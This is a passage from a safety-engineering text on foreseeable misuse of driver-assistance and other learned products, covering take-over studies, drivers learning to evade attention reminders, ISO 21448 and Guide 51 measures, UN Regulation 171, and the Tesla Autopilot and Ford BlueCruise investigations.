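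The metric is accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right, and Patel and Jung report no value for it. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system detects rare events. If 10 drives in 1,000 involve misuse, a system that never detects any scores 99%. Reporting the share of misuse detected and the rate of false alarms separately would be better. The metric also counts a late take-over as misuse only if a hazard occurs, so chance can determine whether the same behaviour is classified as misuse.

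The paper's main results are conditional probabilities, and they contain two errors. Patel and Jung give these counts:

| Condition | Cases |
|---|---|
| Timely take-over and hazard | 10 |
| Misjudgement, timely take-over and hazard | 6 |
| Late take-over and hazard | 2 |
| Misjudgement, late take-over and hazard | 8 |
| False recognition, late take-over and hazard | 2 |

Of the 10 cases with a timely take-over and a hazard, 6 also involved misjudgement, so the probability of misjudgement under those conditions is 6/10, or 60%. Patel and Jung invert the fraction and get 10/6 = 1.67, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. They interpret it as misjudgement being 1.67 times more likely.

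For late take-overs, the inverted fraction is 2/8 = 0.25, so they conclude that misjudgement is much less likely when the driver is late. Inverting it back gives 8/2 = 4, which can't be a probability. A group of 2 cases can't contain 8 misjudged ones, so the counts or their labels must also be wrong.

The five rows add up to 28, the total number of hazards, so they may be separate groups. If so, 6 of the 16 hazards that followed a timely take-over involved misjudgement (38%), compared with 8 of the 12 that followed a late one (67%). Misjudgement would then be more common after a late take-over, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

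Even the corrected figures would cover only drives that ended in a hazard. To find out whether late take-overs are dangerous, one also has to know how many of the 22 controlled drives had one. If 10 did, then 12 of 22 late take-overs led to a hazard (55%), compared with 16 of 28 timely ones (57%), and lateness made almost no difference. The study is therefore more useful as a test procedure than as evidence about drivers. Patel and Jung call for real-world data and tests of other time limits.

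### Is a slow take-over misuse?

The 1.77-second limit is very strict. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), which Patel and Jung cite, 26 drivers were asked to resume control without time pressure after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), so even the fastest response would have missed the limit. People respond faster in emergencies, but Zhang and colleagues still found averages of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 2.72 seconds overall.

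A limit of 1.77 seconds therefore classifies many people who respond at a normal speed as misusing the car. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton said designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

The scenario comes from an earlier paper by Patel and colleagues on highly automated driving, where the driver may do other things until the car signals them to intervene. ISO expects the driver to be able to intervene within a time appropriate to the permitted activity. If the car permits reading but allows too little time to put the newspaper down, the specification is insufficient and the driver has done nothing wrong.

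It seems better to reserve "misuse" for what the driver was doing before a takeover request, and to treat the response time as a measure of controllability. ISO's definition of misuse includes unintended behaviour, so a team could call a slow response misuse without blaming anyone, but that label encourages the team to look for ways to speed up the driver when the car could issue the request earlier.

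Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average take-over time, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 44 metres. In a Level 2 car, holding the phone is the misuse, and the extra 44 metres are part of its effect on controllability.

### How attention changes over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on field studies of Level 2 systems. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent each of 29 drivers a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks. They analysed 138.8 hours of driving on highways and similar roads at over 25 mph.

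The researchers measured the share of time drivers spent on tasks that needed both their hands and their eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before the updates) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
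| B (after the first) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (after both) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction with it later more than tripled. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time throughout. The IIHS news release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were more distracted with the system, but for Groups A and B this was true only in the second half of the month.

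These percentages come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group B's odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 4.37 times as high in the second half as in the first, but the confidence interval runs from 1.20 to 15.8. The same comparison for group A was not statistically significant.

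The updates may not explain why group C was different. The researchers recruited its members for heavier highway use and gave them training that emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. Drivers in all groups also chose when to switch the system on, and they may have preferred easy stretches of road, where they would have felt freer to eat or use a phone even without it.

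Ratios can make a rare behaviour sound common. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, which covers an earlier analysis, reported that drivers used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In the 2024 report, group A had both hands off for 6.2% of its Pilot Assist time in weeks 3 and 4, about four minutes in total.

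Other evidence also suggests that drivers look away for longer with this kind of assistance. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) includes a year of data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Glances inside the car were longer when lane centring was active and shorter at higher speeds. Many of the trips were employees' commutes or leisure drives, though, and employees may not drive like customers.

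### Learning the reminders

Drivers also adapt to the safeguards. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Autopilot checked for a turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

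The drivers received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage. Sixteen escalated to a lockout, and 12 of those involved the same driver.

From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The number of silent reminders rose by 39%, but the rate rose by only 26%, so counting alerts without adjusting for miles driven would have exaggerated the increase.

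The video suggests that drivers became less attentive between the first and last weeks. Around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share of time looking off the road rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the system became annoying. A maker that looked only at escalated alerts might instead conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

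The alerts were an imprecise measure of misuse. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. In 126 alerts, drivers met the sensor's requirement with a knee or another part of the body.

Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around alerts, so they can't tell whether drivers were more distracted over whole trips. The fall in escalated alerts is still a benefit if it means fewer very long lapses. IIHS acknowledges that the overall effect on safety is hard to measure, because short lapses may become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

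### Recovery on real roads

In a paper published in November 2026, Wang and Zhou studied recovery outside the simulator, using a dataset of 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 take-overs in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle, excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops.

Most simulator studies measure the time from a take-over request to the driver's response. On the road, a Level 2 driver often intervenes without a request. In 65.6% of take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

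Wang and Zhou therefore also looked at what happened after the system switched off, using time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds.

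A driver can respond promptly and still get closer to a crash for a moment, because braking takes time to slow the car. This is another reason not to treat a fast take-over as a successful one.

The study does not measure misuse, however. The video shows the road but not the driver, so a late intervention could come from distraction or from reasonable confidence that the car would brake. The dataset also contains only take-overs, so it omits drivers who should have intervened but never did. The recordings came from cars running software based on openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Its users volunteered many of them, and these users probably know more about such systems than most owners.

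### What the methods miss

Simulators can distort results in either direction. Drivers may take less care because nobody can get hurt, or respond unusually fast because they expect the experimenter to have planned something. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car.

Volunteers in field studies face real danger, but they know that cameras are recording them. This probably makes them behave better than usual, although it didn't deter the driver with 12 lockouts. Reagan and colleagues also gave every participant about 90 minutes of individual instruction, which may have had a similar effect. Camera data can also be incomplete. Mueller and colleagues had no usable record of where the driver was looking for 42 of the 72 escalated alerts, partly because of darkness and sunglasses.

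Field studies of this size also cannot show how often misuse coincides with hazardous behaviour. The hypothetical highway assistant described earlier makes one trajectory error every 10,000 km, so it would have made about two in the roughly 19,600 km of Autopilot driving that Mueller and colleagues observed. Researchers could instead measure drivers' attention in conditions that often precede an error, such as faded lane markings, because these conditions are much more common than errors.

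Crash reports do capture the coincidence, but they don't record how much of their time with the system drivers in general spend on such activities, so the reports alone can't show whether the activities make a crash more likely. Suppose one-third of the drivers who crashed while using Pilot Assist were eating or holding a phone. If drivers in general do this for a third of their time with the system, as group C did, the crashes are no evidence that it is dangerous. If they do it for 5.7% of the time, as group A did at first, the crash rate during these activities is about eight times the rate at other times.

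Engineers therefore have to combine methods, which can introduce new errors. For example, a recovery rate measured in a simulator with alert volunteers may not apply to someone who has learned over a month to ignore reminders.

### Monitoring after release

A product's users eventually provide far more evidence than any trial. Clause 13 of ISO 21448, added in the 2022 edition, covers activities after users have access to the function. It includes topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. ISO cites monitoring incidents in the field as one example of how to reduce risk in this phase.

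To measure misuse, a maker would need to record more than incidents. It would need the hours and distance driven with the system active to calculate rates. Attempts to switch the system on outside its operational design domain show how often people try one kind of direct misuse. Alerts and driver interventions help measure indirect misuse, but drivers learn to avoid triggering alerts. Examining only trips with alerts would miss those drivers, so the maker should also check a random sample of ordinary driving, with the owners' consent.

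When field data reveal a new misuse, the team adds it to the list of scenarios and works out whether it is direct or indirect for each hazardous behaviour. If a known misuse proves more common than the team assumed, the team has to recalculate the risk. If drivers keep defeating a safeguard, the team has to revise the design, sometimes through a recall, as with Tesla's Autopilot in 2023.

For the invented assistant, the team assumed that drivers were inattentive 10% of the time and predicted one crash per million km, exactly its target. If field data show that drivers are inattentive 25% of the time and everything else stays the same, the prediction rises to 2.5 crashes per million km. To meet the target again, the team could reduce trajectory errors from one per 10,000 km to one per 25,000 km, or improve the monitoring so that it misses 8% of inattention instead of 20%.

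The results also depend on when the maker takes measurements. A maker that had tested Pilot Assist only with group A, and for only two weeks, would have put distraction at 5.7% and missed the later rise to 18.8%. Software updates can change behaviour again, so the maker should record which version each driver was using. The 14 Tesla drivers used cars with 12 different versions.

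## From a misuse scenario to a design requirement

Once a team knows how people are likely to misuse a product, it has to decide what to change. If drivers are likely to stop watching the road, the options range from making the car's steering more reliable to adding a sentence to the manual. Guide 51 ranks such options.

### The order of priority

ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. Inherently safe design removes a hazard or reduces a risk by changing the product or the way it operates. A kitchen chair with a wider base, for example, is less likely to tip when someone stands on it. A guard, such as the cover over a saw blade, leaves the hazard in place but protects people from it. Information for users includes warning labels such as "do not stand on this chair".

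The ranking reflects how each measure can fail. A safe design is likely to stay effective whatever the user does. Even well-designed guards can fail, and people can remove or bypass them. Information has no effect on users who don't read it, don't understand it or ignore it.

A maker can't just pick the cheapest option among design changes, guards and information. ISO/IEC require guards wherever design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, and they don't accept information as a substitute for either. The word "reasonably" leaves some room for judgement. Bolting a chair to the floor would stop it tipping, but few people would want such a chair, and ISO/IEC list suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness among the factors that determine tolerable risk. They also call for a review of what is tolerable when new technology makes improvements affordable. A maker that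 left out a driver-monitoring camera because of its price may have to reconsider as cameras get cheaper.

### Four kinds of measure for learned products

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 has headings for modifying the system, restricting its functions, handing authority back to the driver, and addressing foreseeable misuse. These headings and Guide 51's ranking suggest four kinds of measure for products with learned components.

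The maker can restrict where the function runs. If a highway assistant works only on mapped highways, a driver can't activate it in a city, as long as the car locates itself correctly. Such a restriction is especially useful for a learned component because the maker can limit the component to conditions that its training data covered well.

A second possibility is to reduce the need for a human to watch, which may mean making errors rarer or easy for people to correct. ISO, for example, compares an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of wind from the side. If drivers can cope with the gust, engineers can limit the system's steering so that it causes a similar disturbance at most. The driver then has a good chance of correcting a perception error that nobody predicted.

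The maker can also design the product to detect misuse and respond to it. For example, a car can sound an alarm when a camera detects that the driver is asleep. In Guide 51's terms, such a system is a protective device, so it can fail or the driver can defeat it.

Finally, the product can show its state clearly. A large, steady display that shows whether the steering assistance is on helps a driver who would otherwise let go of the wheel too soon. The display is part of the design, but, like information given to the user, it works only if the driver notices and understands it.

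Software does not always fit into Guide 51's three ranks. An engineer could call the highway restriction inherently safe design, because it changes how the product operates, or a protective device, because it depends on a position sensor. It is more useful to ask what each measure depends on. The limit on steering force does not depend on the driver or the perception software, whereas the camera depends on a clear view, a correct classification and a driver who responds.

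### What the two classes of misuse call for

Direct misuse helps cause the hazardous behaviour, so the designer can either block the misuse or make the product tolerate it. Blocking works well if the product can reliably recognise the misuse and blocking it takes little away from the user. If the product can't recognise the misuse reliably, it has to tolerate it. For example, a highway assistant that sometimes mistakes a city street for a slip road should be able to stop at stop signs, even though its maker never intended it for roads that have them.

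With indirect misuse, the hazardous behaviour would occur even without the misuse. The product therefore has to detect the misuse and restore someone's control, or limit the severity of the resulting harm. Making the hazardous behaviour rarer also helps.

| Misuse | Class | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Driver activates a highway function in a city | Direct | Block activation, or add detection of stop signs |
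| Clinician submits a child's X-ray to software for adults | Direct | Reject the file, or train the software on children's X-rays |
| User repeats a photograph of a mole until the result is "low risk" | Direct | Keep the first "see a doctor" result on screen |
| Driver falls asleep in a Level 2 car | Indirect | Wake the driver, or stop the car safely |
| Passenger unbuckles the seat belt | Indirect | Sound a warning and reduce speed |
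| Radiologist signs a report without looking at the image | Indirect | Ask for the radiologist's own reading before showing the software's |

The mole app shows how a design can tolerate misuse. Taking up to three photographs could raise the chance of a false "low risk" result from 10% to about 27%. If the app keeps its first "see a doctor" result for that mole regardless of later photographs, the chance falls back to 10%. This works without limiting how many photographs the user takes or detecting why they take them.

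### Deriving a requirement

The invented highway assistant makes 100 trajectory errors per million km, with an inattentive driver in 10% of them and a crash in half of the cases the monitor misses. If the monitor misses a share *m* of the inattention at those moments:

crashes per million km = 100 × 0.10 × *m* × 0.5 = 5*m*

With a miss rate *m* of 20%, this gives the original one crash per million km. Halving that crash rate requires *m* to be at most 10%. The team could write the requirement as: "When conditions that cause trajectory errors are present and the driver is inattentive, the system shall restore the driver's attention in time to correct the error in at least 90% of cases."

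The requirement must specify the conditions in which the miss rate applies. If misses are three times as likely when the trajectory fails, as in the example of low sun and sunglasses, a monitor with an average miss rate of 10% would miss 30% in those moments and allow 1.5 crashes per million km. To miss only 10% in those moments, it would need an average miss rate of about 3.3%.

Specifying the 10% limit directly is better than relying on the average, because the factor of three is an estimate. The 10% limit is also easier to test. If engineers stage independent trials in the difficult conditions, 29 in a row without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that the average in ordinary driving is below 3.3% would take about 89 trials without a miss, and engineers would still have to verify the factor of three.

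The team can get part of the improvement from a restriction at roadworks instead of the monitor. If half of the trajectory errors happen at roadworks, and the car recognises 90% of roadworks early enough to hand over safely, the restriction prevents 45 of the 100 errors. The monitor can then miss about 18% of inattention and still meet the target. This is one reason to consider restrictions first. However, the handover needs an attentive driver, so the team has to add a late response at roadworks to its list of hazards.

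"In time" also needs a number. A monitor that waits before it warns will miss the start of every lapse, even if its camera makes no mistakes. If a driver would have looked away for 20 seconds, but the monitor warns after 5 seconds and the driver takes another second to look up, the road is still unwatched for 6 of the 20 seconds. An error at a random point in the lapse would have a 30% chance of falling within those 6 seconds. With a 5-second delay, the monitor could meet the 10% limit only if lapses would otherwise last at least a minute.

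### The requirements in UN Regulation 171

Regulators have set time limits. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2 systems. The original version entered into force in September 2024. It requires manufacturers to take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver and against unauthorised modification of the system. The introduction also mentions preventing foreseeable risks of "abuse", so the regulation covers some behaviour that ISO 21448 leaves out.

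Several requirements concern direct misuse. The system must be off at the start of each trip, and only a deliberate action by the driver can turn it on. It may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the car can monitor the driver for disengagement, and the system has not detected that it is outside its boundaries. Its boundaries are the conditions in which its maker designed it to assist the driver.

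The last condition is weaker than it looks, because a system can be outside its boundaries without detecting it. UNECE requires only that a system "aim to" detect its boundaries. If it can't detect a particular boundary, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe. This rule is sensible for learned components, because often no sensor can measure their limits, but its value depends on how hard the authority questions the manufacturer.

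For indirect misuse, the system has to monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. At speeds above 10 km/h, the original version sets these latest times for a driver who keeps looking away:

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest response | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Visual warning, normally with a sound or vibration | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger warning, always with a sound or vibration | 267 m |
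| 13 seconds | Instruction to take over the steering at once | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

A driver who lets go of the wheel must receive a visual request within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the system can confirm that they are not looking away. A sound or vibration must follow within 10 seconds, and the car must begin to stop within another 10. Makers may skip stages or act sooner. If the car has begun such a stop more than once, the driver must not be able to reactivate the system until the car is restarted.

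Drivers in the American field study of Autopilot learned to satisfy the reminders and look away again. UNECE deals with this by requiring a strategy for repeated short glances, such as an immediate warning. A glance back at the road has to last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and looking at the dashboard doesn't count.

Other provisions make the system's state clear and keep its actions controllable. Its controls must be distinguishable, which would have helped the researcher whose Tesla sped up when she meant to change lanes. A driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg. If the car starts to cross a lane marking because the system has reached its limits, the system must warn the driver and keep assisting as far as it can, instead of suddenly cutting out.

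### Is five seconds too long?

In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, welcomed most of these rules but argued for a shorter time limit. Under the older UN Regulation 79, a driver could keep both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and for a minute before the system switched itself off. At 120 km/h, the car would travel two kilometres in that minute. Switching off is also a poor response to a driver who may be asleep, so the controlled stop in Regulation 171 is an improvement.

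He objects to how long drivers may look away from the road, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's general rules for distraction warnings in cars already set a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, with 1.5 seconds more in exceptional situations. Regulation 171 makes the longer limit the norm for systems that encourage drivers to look away. According to UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), countries have since voted 35 to 0 for a UN regulation based on the EU rules.

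For the 20-second lapse above, a 3.5-second limit would reduce the unprotected share from 30% to 22.5%, and a two-second limit to 15%. The gain is worthwhile, though neither limit would meet the 10% requirement by itself. Shorter limits also produce more warnings for harmless glances, such as one at a road sign the camera doesn't detect. Mütze's case for 3.5 seconds is strong because car makers already have to meet that limit in Europe. Justifying a two-second limit would require evidence that drivers would tolerate the alerts.

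### Hands-free driving and automated driving

The rules have since moved towards letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a new series of amendments to Regulation 171. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the amendments allow the car to begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead.

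ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE concedes in the original regulation that monitoring cannot directly assess such cognitive disengagement. It also reports that Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but had reservations because the extensions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

Removing the hands check also removes a second way to catch inattention. If a camera misses 20% of inattention and a steering-wheel sensor catches half of what the camera misses, the two together miss 10%. Without the sensor, the camera would have to miss only 10% by itself to do as well. But a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, since drivers have passed Autopilot's check with a knee. A hands-free car with an excellent camera could be safer than a hands-on car with no camera, so the amendments are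 defensible if authorities require the cameras to perform much better.

Automated driving changes both the user's role and how they might misuse the vehicle. UNECE describes an activated automated lane-keeping system as being "in primary control of the vehicle". A wider set of rules followed in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes between functions that need a person to take over on request and functions that do not. A system that needs a person to take over must check that they are ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

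This addresses the late take-overs from the simulator study better than a strict limit on the driver's response time would. The designer assumes that some people will be asleep or in the back seat and gives the car something safe to do. The readiness check also helps prevent mode confusion, because the car does not give up control to someone who thinks it is still driving.

The rules take the form of a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and draft UN Regulation 185, which would let countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

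### The Tesla Autopilot investigation

The best-documented attempt to add a countermeasure to cars people already owned involved Tesla's Autopilot. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the investigation combined crash analysis, human factors studies and vehicle evaluations.

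NHTSA analysed 956 crashes up to 30 August 2023. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* gives the starting date as January 2018 and the total number of deaths as 29. NHTSA set aside 489 of the crashes because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. Teslarati quotes the agency's breakdown of the other 467:

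| Type of crash | Number | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, the steering function | 111 | 24% |
| The car left the road in low traction, such as on a wet surface | 145 | 31% |

These groups need different countermeasures. The frontal crashes fit the pattern of indirect misuse, because the car failed to avoid something and the driver failed to intervene. Better attention monitoring could have prevented some of them. The second group looks more like mode confusion. A driver who nudges the wheel and doesn't notice that Autosteer has switched off needs a clearer signal, or a system that resumes after a small correction. In the third group, an attentive driver might still have skidded, so a system that slows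 the car or doesn't operate on slippery roads could do more than an alert. Whether using Autopilot on those roads was misuse depends on what Tesla had told drivers.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had a "weak driver engagement system" that did not suit its "permissive operating capabilities" (Carrier Management, 2024). The car let drivers use the system widely but did little to check that they were watching. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury later held Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash.

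These counts are good evidence about Autopilot's design. If an attentive driver would have had time to respond in 211 crashes, the maker could no longer treat the driver's attention as a reliable safeguard. We can't tell from the counts how dangerous Autopilot was, because they don't include the distance driven.

### Did the recall work?

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for all its models with any version of Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with the agency's view, according to Quartz, but agreed to add controls and alerts to encourage drivers to stay attentive. It delivered them as a software update, so most owners didn't have to visit a workshop.

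The recall succeeded in getting the new software installed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, had received it by January 2026. Few recalls of physical parts are likely to reach that rate. But the figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention with the new software.

When NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024, it opened another, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited crashes after the update and preliminary tests of updated cars. Its letter to Tesla mentioned at least 20 such crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

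Twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that the update had failed or that it had prevented many others. The tests are more informative because they compare the same situation before and after the change. When the cabin camera was obscured, NHTSA could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. According to Quartz, Consumer Reports found that the updated car neither limited Autopilot nor told the driver to pay attention when the camera was covered and the driver had one hand on the wheel. It also found that the more visible warnings drew the driver's eyes away from the road, which could itself delay a response.

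Under Regulation 171, a car that could not monitor its driver would not be allowed to activate the system. That rule would have been a stronger remedy than larger warnings, but it would also have inconvenienced owners whose cameras were dirty or faulty.

The remedy was also weak because part of it required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. People who keep an optional safeguard on are probably more careful already. If half of drivers keep it on but account for only 20% of crashes, halving their crash rate will prevent only 10% of all crashes. If every driver had it and it worked equally well, it would prevent 50%. An optional safeguard depends on the user's cooperation, so it is closer to information for use than to a guard.

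A related problem has since appeared in Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also needs constant supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation into crashes in which ordinary road conditions had impaired the car's cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver can compensate for an impaired camera only if they know it is impaired or are already watching the road closely.

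### Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise already had two of the measures that critics wanted from Tesla. It allows hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has approved, and a camera checks where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es nevertheless hit stationary vehicles on highways at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that BlueCruise had been active in both cars.

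The crashes happened on highways, where the system was designed to be used, so restricting it to highways could not have prevented them. NHTSA's separate investigation found that the adaptive cruise control did not respond to stationary objects at 62 mph and above, a limit meant to reduce false braking. Ford's system therefore depended on the driver most when there was little time to react. A team that accepts such a limit should set a stricter requirement for the monitor at those speeds, or lower the maximum speed for hands-free driving at night.

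### Side effects of the countermeasures

ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable risk. The suppressed braking in BlueCruise shows how hard this is, since unwanted braking is also dangerous. Driver monitoring also has several side effects.

More sensitive monitors produce more false alarms. In a hypothetical hour of driving, the driver has 12 lapses of 30 seconds each and is attentive for the other 54 minutes. At its normal setting, the monitor catches 10 lapses and raises a false alarm every nine minutes. A more sensitive setting catches 11 but raises a false alarm every three minutes.

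| Setting | Lapses caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 of 12 | 6 | 63% |
| Sensitive | 11 of 12 | 18 | 38% |

Only the sensitive setting meets the requirement to miss no more than 10% of lapses. But it catches just one more lapse while raising 12 more false alarms, and drivers who learn that most alarms are false may stop responding to them. The requirement should therefore include a maximum rate of false alarms. If no threshold lets the monitor meet both limits, the team needs a better sensor or fewer trajectory errors.

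Annoyance can also lead drivers to switch the assistance off or find a workaround. Mütze notes that in some cars a weight on the steering wheel is enough to pass the hands check. Using a dummy hand or weight is abuse under ISO 21448, but if many drivers do it, the alerts may be bothering attentive drivers too. Combining a hands sensor with a camera makes cheating harder because one trick no longer defeats both.

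A camera that films the driver's face also raises privacy concerns, and a driver who dislikes being filmed may cover it. Regulation 171 requires makers to explain how the system manages privacy. A car could process the images on board and keep only a record of alerts, which would probably satisfy most owners. But the maker could then no longer check video to find out what the monitor had missed, unless some owners agreed to share it.

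The most awkward side effect is that drivers may look up less often because they trust the monitor to sound an alarm at the right moment. In the invented example, reducing the miss rate from 20% to 10% halves the crash rate only if drivers remain inattentive 10% of the time. If they become inattentive 20% of the time, the crash rate is 100 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1 crash per million km, the same as before the improvement.

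The team can allow for this by setting a limit on undetected inattention. To meet the target of half a crash per million km, no more than 1% of trajectory errors can occur while the driver is inattentive and the monitor hasn't caught it in time. A monitor that misses 10% of inattention meets this limit if drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, but not if they are inattentive 20% of the time. Engineers can't verify that the limit is met in an afternoon on a test track, because drivers take weeks to learn how inattentive they can be before the monitor reacts.

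## Warnings, instructions and product claims

Some risk remains even after a team restricts where a product works and adds a monitor. ISO/IEC call this residual risk. Makers explain it through information for use, which includes instructions, labels, warnings and training.

Information is most clearly useful when it describes a limit that the user can't see. Users can't tell that fracture-detection software was trained only on adults' X-rays, so the maker has to state this in writing. Information can also prompt an action in time, as when a car displays an instruction to take the wheel. It also lets people decide whether to accept a risk. Someone who knows that a mole app misses one melanoma in ten may prefer to see a doctor.

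Information for users comes last in Guide 51's order of priority and can't replace safe design or guards. If a maker can stop a highway driving function from starting in a city, a line in the manual forbidding city use is not enough.

### What makes a good warning

ISO/IEC Guide 51 (Clause 7.4.2) recommends writing and presenting instructions and warnings separately. Instructions explain how to use the product and avoid misusing it. A warning describes the hazard, the harm it could cause, and the consequences of ignoring the warning. It should be conspicuous, legible, durable, concise and unambiguous, and written in an official language of the country where people will use the product. Signal words such as "Danger" and a suitable type size help attract attention.

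"Use with caution" fails this test because it names no hazard. A better warning for the mole app would be "Warning: This app can miss skin cancer. If you skip an examination because of a 'low risk' result, your treatment may start too late."

Standards also have to specify whether the information goes on the product or its packaging, at the point of sale, or in the manual. A limit that might change someone's mind about buying the product is of little use in a manual they can't read until they've bought it.

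ISO/IEC advise against unnecessary information because it tends to make the essential information less useful. Manufacturers have an incentive to ignore this advice, since an injured customer is more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one.

### Where warnings fail

A warning works only if people notice it, understand it, believe it, act on it, and remember it the next time. If four in five people got through each step, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, would still be following the warning later. Making the warning impossible to overlook would raise this to only 41%, because people would still drop out at the other four steps.

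Some drivers do not notice that their car has changed modes. This presumably happened in some of the Autopilot crashes that followed the steering function being switched off by accident.

Understanding a warning doesn't guarantee that people follow it, as ISO's example of the single-use medical device illustrates.

Warnings are especially hard to believe when a product rarely fails. The invented highway assistant makes one trajectory error every 10,000 km on average. If errors occur at random, about 90% of drivers will see none in their first 1,000 km and 61% none in their first 5,000 km, so their experience will seem to contradict the manual.

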